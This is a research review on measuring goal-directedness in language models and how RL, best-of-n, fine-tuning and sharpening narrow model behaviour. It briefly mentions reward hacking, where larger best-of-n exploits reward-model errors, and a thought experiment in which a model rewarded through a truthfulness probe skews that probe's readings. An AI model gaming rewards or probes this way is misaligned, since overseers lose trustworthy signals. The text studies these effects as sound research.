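Both are possible, as a small example shows. A building has four corridors. The north and east corridors lead to an exit, the north one by a slightly shorter way, and the south and west corridors are dead ends. Later, someone locks a gate across the north corridor and puts up a sign saying so at the entrance. Four policies choose a corridor on each run:

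- The habit always takes the north corridor.
- The mixer picks at random among the corridors that currently lead out.
- The planner works out the shortest way that is still open and takes it.
- The guesser picks at random among all four, whatever the sign says.

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2, so an even choice between two corridors has 1 bit of entropy and an even choice among four has 2 bits.

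| Policy | Entropy, gate open | Gets out, gate open | Entropy, gate locked | Gets out, gate locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | 0 bits | 100% | 0 bits | 0% |
| Mixer | 1 bit | 100% | 0 bits | 100% |
| Planner | 0 bits | 100% | 0 bits | 100% |
| Guesser | 2 bits | 50% | 2 bits | 25% |

The habit is as narrow as a policy can be, but it does nothing to get out once its corridor is closed. The mixer always gets out, even though it has more entropy than the habit while the gate is open. The habit and the planner behave identically while the gate is open, so we can tell them apart only by locking it.

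Pursuing a goal does limit entropy. A policy that always gets out can't give any probability to dead ends, so with n working corridors its entropy is at most log₂ n. The guesser would have to lose one of its 2 bits to become reliable. Losing the other bit too, by settling on a single corridor, would not get it out any more often. When the gate closes, only one corridor works, so the limit falls to zero and the mixer becomes as narrow as the planner. Low entropy on a task may therefore mean only that few approaches work.

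### Why diversity metrics miss the difference

Running a policy repeatedly with the gate open tests across-sample consistency, and both the habit and the planner are fully consistent in this sense. Comparing runs with the gate open to runs with it locked tests across-situation consistency, which the planner and the mixer have but the habit lacks.

The habit and the planner have the same distribution over corridors while the gate is open, so no statistic computed from their samples can distinguish them, however many samples there are. The same limit applies to every measure of lost diversity computed on one prompt at a time.

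Pooling samples from different situations helps, but not enough. The total entropy of the choices splits into two parts:

H(corridor) = H(corridor | situation) + I(corridor; situation)

The first part is the variety that remains within each situation. The second, called mutual information, measures how much the choice depends on the situation. If the gate is locked on half the runs, the habit scores 0 + 0, the planner 0 + 1, the guesser 2 + 0 and the mixer 0.5 + 0.31. Diversity metrics computed on one prompt measure the first part. The second part separates the planner from the habit, but a policy that went north when the gate was open and into the south dead end when it was locked would also score 0 + 1. Telling that policy from the planner requires recording whether each run got out.

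Even consistency across samples is easy to mismeasure in language models that reason before they act. Once a model has finished reasoning, the probability of the token that names its move approaches 1, even if another run would reach a different move. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore estimated the entropy of a model's moves through a grid from how often it chose each move over repeated runs, rather than from the token's probability.

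Arghal and colleagues also compared the model's choices with a reference policy that divides its probability evenly among equally good moves. The distance from this reference increases with both narrowness and error. If the north and east corridors were equally long, a policy that always went north would be about 0.31 bits from the reference in Jensen–Shannon divergence, even though it never failed. To separate narrowness from error, they also report the share of moves that are optimal, which would be 100% for that policy. To test whether the model behaved consistently across situations, they rotated and reflected the grids and swapped the start with the goal, which changes the right moves without making the task harder. *AgentPerturb* (2026) alters what agents encounter during a task while preserving its goal, and finds that such changes consistently lower the agents' performance.

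### Acting differently when actions have different effects

Locking the gate informally applies Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent. They also turn this definition into a procedure. They distinguish the events of a single run, such as which corridor the policy takes and whether it gets out, from "mechanisms", the rules that connect these events. The building's layout is one mechanism, and the policy's way of choosing is another. An experimenter changes one mechanism, holds the rest fixed except the policy's way of choosing, and checks whether that changes too.

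When the gate closes, the planner switches from north to east, and the mixer switches from an even split to always going east, so both pass this check. The habit and the guesser choose as before, so neither counts as an agent.

A further check shows whether a policy changes its choice because of the consequences. The experimenter makes every run end in the same place, whichever corridor the policy takes, and then moves the exits again. The planner now has no reason to switch corridors. A policy that still switched would be reacting to the sign, perhaps because it had learned to avoid any option marked "closed". A policy following that rule could pass an ordinary blocked-route test without any representation of getting out.

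To use this procedure, the experimenter has to know which variables matter, be able to change each mechanism separately, and make sure that the system learns of the change before it chooses. If someone locked the gate without putting up a sign, the planner would walk into it, just as a system acting from habit would. A capable model that misread the sign would fail too. Arghal and colleagues warn that consistent failure can come from limited ability rather than the absence of a goal.

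Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies agents correctly only under several assumptions, including that agents choose optimally in every situation. Without that assumption, the policy that responds to the locked gate by entering the south dead end could pass as an agent, because its way of choosing does change.

The answer also depends on which variables the experimenter includes and what the experimenter counts as the system. If the variables include the end of the corridor but not the exit, the procedure labels reaching the end of the corridor as the objective. The habit by itself isn't an agent, but the habit together with its training would count as one if training with the gate locked would have produced a habit of going east.

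### Predicting choices from a goal

Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure with degrees, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG is how much better than chance we can predict a policy's choices by assuming that it optimizes some utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is.

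Suppose getting out has a utility of 1 and not getting out has a utility of 0. For each success rate u, one finds the policy with the highest entropy among those that get out with probability u. While the gate is open, this policy gives each working corridor a probability of u/2 and each dead end (1 − u)/2. It commits to nothing beyond what the success rate requires. One then picks the u that best predicts the real policy's choices and subtracts the score of a blind guess among the four corridors:

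MEG(π) = max over u of [average of log π_u(corridor)] − log(1/4)

The average is over the corridors that the real policy π takes, and π_u is the highest-entropy policy with success rate u.

| Policy | MEG, gate open | MEG, gate locked |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | 1 bit | 0.4 bits |
| Mixer | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Planner | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Guesser | 0 bits | 0 bits |

While the gate is open, the habit and the planner don't score higher for being narrower than the mixer. The hypothesis predicts only that a policy will take one of the two working corridors, and all three do. When the gate is locked, the planner and the mixer score twice as high, because a policy is less likely to take the one remaining corridor by accident. MacDermott and colleagues saw the same effect in a small simulated grid, where the best policy's score for reaching the goal area fell as they enlarged the area and the task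 became easier.

The habit scores 0.4 bits even though it never gets out, because it fails so regularly that the hypothesis of a policy with u = 0, which avoids the exit, predicts its failures better than chance. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the measure treats avoiding an outcome as goal-directed. They mention a signed version that gives a negative score to any policy that does worse than chance, which would put the habit at −0.4.

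If nobody knows the utility function, one can search for the function that fits best, but some function fits almost any behavior. A utility function that values going north perfectly predicts a policy that always goes north, and the policy gets the maximum score of 2 bits. While the gate is open, both the habit and the planner get this score, but no such function gives the mixer more than 1 bit. Scored this way, MEG would rank narrow policies above varied ones and amount to another measure of across-sample consistency.

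MacDermott and colleagues warn that, given enough utility functions to choose from, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions, so they consider it uninformative to score a language model on the text it writes. A model that ended every answer with the same sentence, as text-davinci-002 nearly did, would score as if it were aiming at that sentence. Their remedy is to define utility over outcomes that exclude the system's own actions. Another remedy is to penalize complicated utility functions.

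Requiring a single utility function to explain both situations also exposes the problem. If the gate is locked on half the runs, the scores in bits are:

| Policy | If it values getting out | If it values going north |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | 0.05 | 2 |
| Mixer | 1.5 | 0 |
| Planner | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Guesser | 0 | 0 |

Valuing the north corridor still explains the habit perfectly, but it now explains little of what the planner does.

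Computing MEG requires being able to run other policies in the same environment, so records of past behavior aren't enough, and the calculation may be infeasible in large environments. MacDermott and colleagues tried it only in small simulations. The score also depends on the situations a policy encounters. Two nearly identical policies that differ in their first step may spend the rest of their time in different places and get very different scores. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that deliberately changing the environment, as Kenton and colleagues do, might distinguish a true goal from one that merely fits the usual situations.

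Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. They hold that a score reflects how well a chosen formal model fits a system, and that many goals fit the same behavior. The planner's choices in the two situations are consistent with aiming for an exit, for fresh air or for the shortest walk. More tests could rule out some of these goals, but a more finely specified goal will always fit the results.

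They also point to goals that a policy can't affect. If all four corridors led out, every policy would do equally well. MacDermott and colleagues give such cases a score of zero, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so it doesn't show that the policy lacks the goal. Goals are harder still to measure when other agents are involved. If two people are leaving and each corridor is wide enough for one, the best choice for each depends on what the other will do, and this soon becomes intractable to work out as the number of decisions grows.

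These objections are strong against claims to have found a system's one true goal, but much weaker against the comparison between the habit and the planner. Someone has to choose getting out as the outcome to measure, but once they have, the difference between 0% and 100% with the gate locked doesn't depend on the observer.

### Training for many ways to one end

Reinforcement learning has a standard method for producing policies like the mixer. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning rewards a policy for its entropy at every step as well as for its results:

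J(π) = average over runs of Σₜ [ r(sₜ, aₜ) + α · H(π(· | sₜ)) ]

Here sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is the action, and α sets the weight of entropy relative to reward. This is the entropy bonus discussed earlier, without a reference model and added up over a sequence of actions. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017) show in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* that the best policy takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the action's reward plus the later rewards and entropy bonuses it leads to. They describe the aim as learning every way of performing a task, instead of only the best one.

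With a reward of 1 for getting out, a reward of 0 for a dead end and α = 0.1, the best policy divides its choices evenly between north and east and enters a dead end about once in 22,000 runs. At α = 1, it enters one on 27% of runs. The policy's choices therefore stay within the working corridors only if α is small compared with the difference in reward between success and failure. But if one working corridor earns slightly more than the other, a very small α concentrates the policy on that corridor, just as a very small β would. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) emphasizes that maximum-entropy RL doesn't maximize expected reward, and shows that it suits tasks in which the goal itself is uncertain.

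Because later entropy also counts, the policy favors places where several actions will still be available. Suppose both corridors earn the same reward, but the east one divides into four passages that all lead out. The policy then goes east on 80% of runs, which makes all five routes out equally likely.

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, ran a test much like the blocked-corridor test. In a simulation, they trained policies to push a puck to a target and then placed an obstacle in the way. The policy from standard reinforcement learning always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. The maximum-entropy policy had learned many routes and often got around it.

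It didn't need to re-plan, since some of its usual routes happened to miss the obstacle. In the building, the equivalent is a policy that keeps choosing evenly between north and east after the gate closes. It gets out on half its runs without responding to the gate, and over five attempts it has a 97% chance of getting out at least once. The planner gets out on its first attempt every time, but a test that allows many attempts can make spare routes look like re-planning.

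A policy that has learned several ways to do a task can still fail if the task changes enough. When Eysenbach and Levine moved the hole in a peg-insertion task, both kinds of policy succeeded when the shift was small. At 1.5 to 2 centimeters, only the maximum-entropy policy still succeeded, and with larger shifts neither did.

Another of their simulations shows that a policy can be narrow at some points in a run and varied at others. The policy had to pass close to areas that carried a large penalty and then cross open ground. Under maximum-entropy training, its entropy was low near the penalized areas and rose afterward. Adding the same amount of noise everywhere to a standard policy could also get it around a new obstacle, but the noise pushed it into the penalized areas. Averaging entropy over the whole run would hide the fact that it is low only where a deviation would incur a large penalty.

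### What concentration can still contribute

Concentration can make goal pursuit more reliable by removing the runs in which a policy abandons its task. Suppose a policy acts like the planner on 80% of runs and like the guesser on the other 20%. With the gate open, it gets out 90% of the time, and its MEG for getting out is about 0.53 bits. If training eliminates the runs in which it acts like the guesser, its success rate rises to 100% and its MEG to 1 bit. The benefit is larger on long tasks, where small chances of error at each step add up. MacDermott and colleagues likewise found that goal-directedness in their simulated grid fell toward zero as they replaced more of a good policy's actions with random ones.

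But training with the gate open would have the same visible effect on a policy that acts like the habit on 80% of runs and like the guesser on the rest:

| Starting policy | Gets out, gate open: before and after training | Gets out, gate locked: before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| 80% planner, 20% guesser | 90%, then 100% | 85%, then 100% |
| 80% habit, 20% guesser | 90%, then 100% | 5%, then 0% |

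With the gate open, the two policies have the same success rate and entropy throughout training, and their entropy falls from 0.85 bits to zero. With the gate locked, the trained planner-based policy succeeds every time. The habit-based policy no longer succeeds at all, because training has eliminated the runs in which the guesser happened to turn east.

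## Can the same narrowing be produced without reinforcement learning?

Developers can narrow a policy without reinforcement learning. Four common methods are asking a model for highly rated text, selecting the best of several samples, fine-tuning on selected samples, and sharpening the model's own probabilities. If one of these methods produces the same distribution over outputs as reward training, the resulting systems can differ in agency only if agency depends on something besides those outputs.

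### Asking for a high rating

To condition a model on ratings, trainers collect texts that people have rated, write each rating in front of its text, and continue ordinary likelihood training on the result. The model learns which texts follow which ratings. A user then starts the prompt with a high rating, and the model continues with the kind of text that usually earns one. If the model has learned this perfectly, it produces each text with probability proportional to

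reference(x) · P(high rating | x)

This has the same form as the penalized target under the Bayesian reading, with the high rating as the evidence. In the three-answer example, the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose raters give a high rating to A 10% of the time, to B 80% and to C 90%. Conditioned on a high rating, the model gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.15, 0.62 and 0.23.

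Some safety researchers argued in 2022 that conditioning preserves more variety than reward training. In the example, conditioning on a single high rating preserves much of the variety, but only because one rating is weak evidence. Conditioning on fifty independent high ratings, which corresponds to β = 0.02, would give C 99% of the probability.

In practice, users ask for ratings that occur in the data, which limits the narrowing. If a user asks for a score that a tenth of the texts reached, the model produces roughly a random draw from the best tenth, which is less likely to exploit the raters' mistakes than the single highest-scoring text. However, the model must learn to write text of every quality instead of only good text, and it tends to perform somewhat worse. One advocate admitted they had never seen anyone check whether models trained this way lose variety too.

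### Selecting the best of n

In best-of-n sampling, which Kirk and colleagues used as a comparison, a program returns the highest-scoring of n answers drawn from the reference model. This procedure has its own output distribution. Let F(x) be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than x, and F⁻(x) the probability that it scores lower. If no two texts have the same score, the procedure returns x with probability

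F(x)ⁿ − F⁻(x)ⁿ

because all n draws must score no higher than x, but not all of them lower. With rewards of 0 for A, 1 for B and 1.1 for C, this gives:

| n | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 4 | 13% | 53% | 34% |
| 16 | under 0.1% | 19% | 81% |
| 64 | 0% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Only the ranking of the answers affects these numbers. They would be the same if C earned 1.0001, but the penalized target at β = 0.01 would then leave B almost three times as likely as C. With enough samples, best-of-n therefore almost always picks the answer with the highest reward, even if its lead is negligible. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that a larger n can also worsen reward hacking, because drawing more samples makes it easier to find answers that exploit the reward model's errors.

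The KL from the reference model nevertheless stays small. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that it is at most

ln n − (n − 1)/n

which is about 1.84 at n = 16. To see where the formula comes from, suppose that every text is so improbable that no text is likely to be drawn twice. Rank the texts by reward and let u be the fraction that score below a given text. A single draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, while the best of n has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL is the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) for the winner, and the average of ln u is −1/n, which gives the formula.

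Many earlier papers had used the formula as if it were exact. Beirami and colleagues show that it can greatly overestimate the KL when there are few possible answers. With two equally likely answers, the true KL never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. For the three answers above, the true KL is 1.62 at n = 16.

A KL of 1.84 is enough to reduce six equally common types of answer to one. But selection changes the mix of types only if the types differ in score, which may be why the best-of-16 summaries in Kirk and colleagues' experiment stayed so varied. At this small divergence, the best of 16 beats a single draw up to 94% of the time. Beirami and colleagues cite several studies in which best-of-n won more comparisons than penalized reinforcement learning at the same KL.

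The formula also implies that best-of-n needs millions of samples to make a one-in-a-million answer nearly certain, since that requires a KL of about 13.8. Reward training can get there in stages if the intermediate steps earn some reward, as they did in the partial-credit experiment by Clay and colleagues.

### Fine-tuning on the winners

Drawing n answers for every question takes a lot of compute, so developers often fine-tune a model on the selected answers instead, as Meta did for Llama 2. This fine-tuning minimizes the forward KL to the best-of-n distribution, so a model can narrow drastically under a mode-covering objective. text-davinci-002 may be an example, since participants in the 2022 debate believed that OpenAI had trained it to imitate highly rated samples.

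Filtered fine-tuning even begins with the same update as reinforcement learning. Suppose developers sample from a model, keep the correct answers and take one likelihood step on them. Averaged over all the samples, that step follows

average of r(x) · ∇ log q(x) over texts x that the model writes

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the gradient that REINFORCE uses to raise expected reward. After the first step, the two methods diverge. Reinforcement learning draws new samples from the updated model, while filtered fine-tuning goes on using the old ones.

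The old samples contain three B's for every C. If both answers are correct and earn the same reward, a flexible model fitted to the filtered samples will keep that ratio. Filtering and fitting again changes nothing, because every answer is already correct. Gradient ascent on the reward had pushed the ratio to 74 to 1 by the time accuracy reached 99.9%. With a right-or-wrong reward, filtered fine-tuning can therefore produce a less narrow model than reinforcement learning does. If developers instead rank the answers and keep the best, each round narrows the model further, and two rounds of best-of-4 give the same distribution as one round of best-of-16.

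### Sharpening the model's own probabilities

A model can also narrow without any outside reward. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, define sharpening as any process that tilts a model toward the answers it is most certain about. The simplest measure of certainty is the answer's log probability under the model. This is easy to compute for a given answer, but finding the answer with the highest log probability can be intractable, so sharpening can produce answers that ordinary sampling rarely reaches.

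Huang and colleagues drew up to 50 answers per question and kept the most probable one. This beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task they tried, but beat greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, for only some. They then fine-tuned Phi-3.5-Mini, a small open model, on its own selected answers. This raised its accuracy over greedy decoding by about 19% on MATH, a set of competition problems, but by only about 2% on GSM8K.

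They also compare filtering with reinforcement learning in theory, using the model's own log probability as the reward in both. Filtering needs more samples when the best answer is rarer in the base model. Reinforcement learning with a bonus for exploration can avoid this for some simple classes of model, sometimes with exponentially fewer samples. Both methods aim at the same sharpened model, so the advantage of reinforcement learning here is that it finds good answers more efficiently.

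Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sharpen a model's distribution by raising the probability of each whole text to a power α, usually 4, and rescaling. Lowering the temperature instead raises the probability of each next token to a power, without regard to what follows. Suppose an answer can start with either of two tokens. The first has a probability of 0.45 and leads to a single answer. The second has a probability of 0.55 and leads to either of two answers, each with a probability of 0.275. Lowering the temperature to 1/4 reduces the first token's probability to 31%, but raising the probabilities of whole texts to the fourth power increases it to 78%, because its one answer is the most probable of the three.

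No one can compute the rescaled distribution directly, so Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The program picks a random position in a draft and has the model rewrite everything after it. It then accepts the new version with a probability that depends mainly on how likely the old and new versions are under the base model. With ten of these steps for every block of 192 tokens, the method generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

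They compared the method with GRPO models trained on MATH. MATH500 is a subset of that benchmark, HumanEval tests programming, and GPQA asks difficult science questions. The scores are percentages of correct answers on a single attempt:

| Model and task | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
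| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

Power sampling also did slightly better than GRPO with all three models on general requests graded by an automated judge. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, its pass@k was higher than GRPO's at every k above 1 and converged with the base model's only at large k.

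The largest gap in the table, almost 60 points on HumanEval, is due more to a poor GRPO run than to power sampling. GRPO barely improved Phi at mathematics, which it was trained on, and made it worse at programming. GRPO did work on the two Qwen models, but lowering the temperature alone produced 54% and 67% of its gain on MATH500.

### How far sharpening explains the gain

Sharpening can help only if a model's more probable answers tend to be right. In the example with three answers, raising the probabilities to the fourth power takes the wrong answer A from 60% to 94%. Huang and colleagues found that correct answers tended to have higher probabilities than incorrect answers for the models and tasks they examined. They also found that selecting by likelihood could hurt when the model was weak at the task or when this selection favored short answers over careful reasoning.

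Zhang, Lu and colleagues ran a harder test in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026). They trained three base models with GRPO and measured how much of the gain power sampling recovers. It recovered between 18% and 27% on MATH500, but gave no consistent improvement on recent problems from AIME, a difficult high-school competition. These results differ from Karan and Du's partly because Zhang and colleagues sampled their base models at a temperature of 0.6, so the starting score already included the gain from a lower temperature. The rest of the difference could come from the models, from better reinforcement learning or from longer answers, which are harder for the sampler. Power sampling left 22% of its AIME answers unfinished, compared with 12% for ordinary sampling.

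It is also unclear whether existing samplers reach their target distribution. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found that, with a realistic amount of compute, the Metropolis–Hastings version mostly moves toward more likely text and then stays there. If separate runs get stuck on different text, this could explain why Karan and Du saw so little loss of variety, since a sampler that converged would keep producing the same few likely answers.

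Talwar and colleagues tested the target itself by training models to match the power distribution. This distribution is also the optimum of the penalized objective when the reward is β(α − 1) · log reference(x), so the training was in effect reinforcement learning that rewarded only an output's probability under the reference model. The gains were noisy and exceeded those from low-temperature sampling only when the base model already suited the task, though moderate training did raise pass@k.

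Talwar and colleagues largely reproduced the gains of one power sampler by periodically keeping the most likely unfinished answers and copying them. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports that choosing the most likely of 32 finished answers gives Qwen2.5-7B a score of 65.0% on MATH500, compared with 70.6% for power sampling. The two results are compatible because only selecting partway through lets the program abandon a poor start.

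Much of the difference between a base model and its narrowed version seems to lie in a few token choices. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the power distribution differs from the base model mainly at a small number of high-entropy positions, which tend to occur close together. Zhang and colleagues found something similar for reinforcement learning. They generated answers with Qwen3-4B-Base but substituted the GRPO model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differed, at about 4% of positions. On 120 AIME problems, accuracy was 10.0% for the base model, 19.3% for the GRPO model and 18.4% for the combination.

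Narrowing the choice at those positions wasn't enough. The GRPO model nearly always opened with "Alright", and starting the base model's answers with that word raised its accuracy to 13.2%. Making it also take its own most probable token at the disputed positions, instead of sampling, raised accuracy only to 14.7%. The rest of the gain depended on taking the token that the GRPO model preferred. The GRPO model also used "Wait" often, but inserting that word at fixed points cut accuracy to 4.5%. For hard problems, then, reward training adds information that sharpening lacks about which option to concentrate on.

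### Policies and predictions

Filtered fine-tuning and conditioning do use the reward, so they can carry the same information as reinforcement learning. In 2022, people disagreed about whether the result is equally an agent. One critic of the agent description thought the question was badly posed. Pre-training is behavior cloning, which means imitating an expert's recorded actions, and here the experts are the people who wrote the internet's text. Behavior cloning and reinforcement learning both produce policies, and the critic saw no reason why only one should produce agents.

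The reply was that the outputs mean different things under the two kinds of training. The likelihood loss is a proper scoring rule, so honest probabilities get the best expected score, as in the earlier example of the coin toss in a story. By contrast, a model rewarded for guessing the tosses of a biased coin should always name the more likely side, and the probability of 1 it gives that side isn't a forecast. The critic objected that the network outputs a probability distribution in both cases.

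Filtered fine-tuning makes the scoring-rule criterion hard to apply. A model fitted to the winners of best-of-16 gives C about 81%, which correctly forecasts how often the selection will return C. Penalized reward training with β ≈ 0.039 has nearly the same target. By the criterion, 81% is a probability in the first model and a preference in the second, although both would write the same texts. On this prompt, the criterion can therefore separate the models only by how they were trained.

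The defender of the agent description also described the "agent" more precisely, as the factor by which the trained model multiplies the reference model's probabilities. The penalty limits how far the trained model can depart from the reference model, and the factor shows where it departs. But best-of-16 only discards samples, and it has such a factor too, which multiplies the probability of A by about 0.0005, B by 0.6 and C by 8. The defender had a stronger objection to treating pre-training as behavior cloning. If the environment only records the output, anything can pass for an agent whose goal is to produce whatever it produced. MacDermott and colleagues later gave much the same reason for not scoring language models on the text they write.

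### When results depend on luck

Korbak, who helped develop the Bayesian reading of the KL penalty, thought the disagreement came down to whether one wants a language model to be a decision-maker that acts in a world or a model of a distribution over texts. A decision-maker may only need the best action in each situation. For a source of knowledge that people converse with, closeness to human text could be valuable in itself. He was replying to a commenter who said that the difference between a generative model and a policy is clearer when the model searches the web or talks to a person, because it then writes only part of the text.

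An invented example shows how much the choice can matter in such a setting. A purchasing program can accept a safe deal worth 6 points or take a gamble that yields 10 points a fifth of the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 2 points. The starting model picks each option half the time, so it averages 4 points.

| Method | Chance of gambling | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 4 |
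| Reward training with a very weak penalty | close to 0% | 6 |
| Fine-tuning on the best of 16 runs | 81% | 2.7 |
| Conditioning on a score of 10 | 100% | 2 |

All three methods narrow the program's choices, but selection and conditioning narrow them toward the worse option. Among 16 runs, at least one gamble usually pays off, and the fine-tuned model learns to make the same choice, which won't reliably pay off again. Reward training also uses the gambles that failed, and its gradient depends on the average result. Trainers can fix the other two methods by rating each decision on its average result over many runs. When a fixed reward function scores a finished text, the score doesn't depend on chance, so this difference disappears.

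### A model and its copy

The most persuasive argument that the training objective matters beyond its effect on outputs was a thought experiment from the same debate. Trainers reward one model according to a probe that reads its internal activity and estimates whether it is being truthful. They then train a second model to imitate the first model's text until the two match almost perfectly. The person who proposed this expected the rewarded model to score higher on the probe because it had been trained to raise that score, which would distort its result but not the copy's. Inspecting the rewarded model's internal activity would then be less reliable than inspecting the copy's, even though the two produce nearly the same text.

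The reasoning seems sound for this reward, but the reward is unusual because it depends on a probe that reads the model's internal activity. The model can therefore increase its reward without changing its text. A reward computed from the text alone gives two models with the same output distribution the same score, even if their internals differ, so it doesn't directly reward changes to the internals. The proposer also didn't regard all fine-tuning as suspect, and agreed with a skeptic that well-calibrated prediction of human demonstrators loses no important safety property.

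With ordinary rewards, a copy can differ from its model in another way. It can match the model almost perfectly on average over the prompts used for copying, yet behave differently in situations that are rare among those prompts. Suppose a copy learns from the planner's choices in the building where someone may lock the north corridor. If the gate is locked in one example out of 10,000, a copy that gives the correct corridor a probability of only 1% has a loss of about 4.6 on that example, which adds less than 0.0005 to its average loss. The copy could therefore have learned only the habit, with almost no effect on the average. If the gate is locked in half the examples, the copy has to respond to it, and the likelihood loss will produce something that behaves like the planner in both situations. Reward training has the same weakness, since a model trained only with the gate open may also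 learn just the habit. In this case, the variety of situations in training matters more than the choice between imitation and reward.

The token-borrowing experiment by Zhang and colleagues partly tests how much two systems with similar accuracy can differ. The test is only partial because their combined system consults the GRPO model at every step, so it isn't a trained copy. In a larger run, the combined system solved 19.0% of the AIME problems on a single attempt, and the GRPO model solved 19.8%. With 256 attempts, the combined system solved 67.5% and the GRPO model 61.4%. The combined system also began its answers in about ten different ways over 16 attempts, while the GRPO model used about three.

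## Do models trained with reinforcement learning pursue goals more consistently?

The evidence is mixed, and none of it isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. A clean test would start from one base model, train one copy by imitation and another by reward on the same tasks, and then change the circumstances, as locking the gate did for the habit and the planner. Each experiment below does only part of this. Some test goal pursuit carefully but compare finished models from several companies, which differ in size, data and every stage of training. Others follow a single model through its training but measure what it writes about goals rather than what it does to reach them.

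### Effort toward a given goal

To separate a lack of ability from a lack of commitment to the goal, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compared how well a model did with how well it could have done:

GD = (R − R_random) / (R_able − R_random)

R is the model's average result, R_random is the result of acting at random, and R_able is the result the model would get by making full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means full use and 0 means no better than chance. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it uses them fully.

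In one of their tasks, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It chooses from three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimeters high, and can measure each one as often as it likes, but the readings are noisy. To estimate R_able, Everitt and colleagues first asked the model only to find the height of a single block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of that size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. Suppose random choice gives towers averaging 15 centimeters, the simulated builder averages 17, and the model averages 16.2. The model's GD is then (16.2 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.6.

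"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. Most scored below 1, the score for a model that fully uses its capabilities toward the goal. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each one only once. Encouragement in the prompt improved results and discouragement worsened them, but even with encouragement the models did not fully use their capabilities.

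One task comes closer to testing how models handle changed circumstances. The model had to plan and build two towers of nearly equal height while the environment replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet built imperfect towers but had very high GD scores, so the disruptions lowered their performance little more than their abilities would predict. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that GD measures a fairly stable property of a model.

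In a separate test, Everitt and colleagues counted how often a model measured a block before answering, as a sign of persistence. Weaker models sometimes got stuck in a loop and kept requesting the same measurement, which a simple count would treat as high persistence.

The comparison can't show what reinforcement learning contributes. It includes no base models, and Everitt and colleagues left out models trained to reason at length because they kept inventing the environment's replies. Everitt and colleagues also note that developers may have trained models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which would discourage them from measuring a block ten times. If so, more reinforcement learning could make a model pursue the goal in its prompt less consistently.

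Arghal and colleagues, whose grid experiments came up earlier, tested a reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. In a third layout, with two equally short routes, it passed through the square with the useless key in 67% of runs. The model could pursue a subgoal when it needed one, but it also seemed to have something like a habit of collecting keys. Since Arghal and colleagues tested only one model, at one stage of its training, the result can't show where either tendency came from.

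Persistence can also be excessive. In a task from *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), participants had a current goal and were offered alternatives, some of them better. The indifference point is how much better an alternative must be before a participant is as likely to switch as to stay.

| Participant | Indifference point | Goals completed |
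|---|---|---|
| Humans | 3.2 | 38.6 |
| GPT-5 | 4.6 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.7 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5 | 39.0 |
| Centaur | −1.7 | 20.1 |

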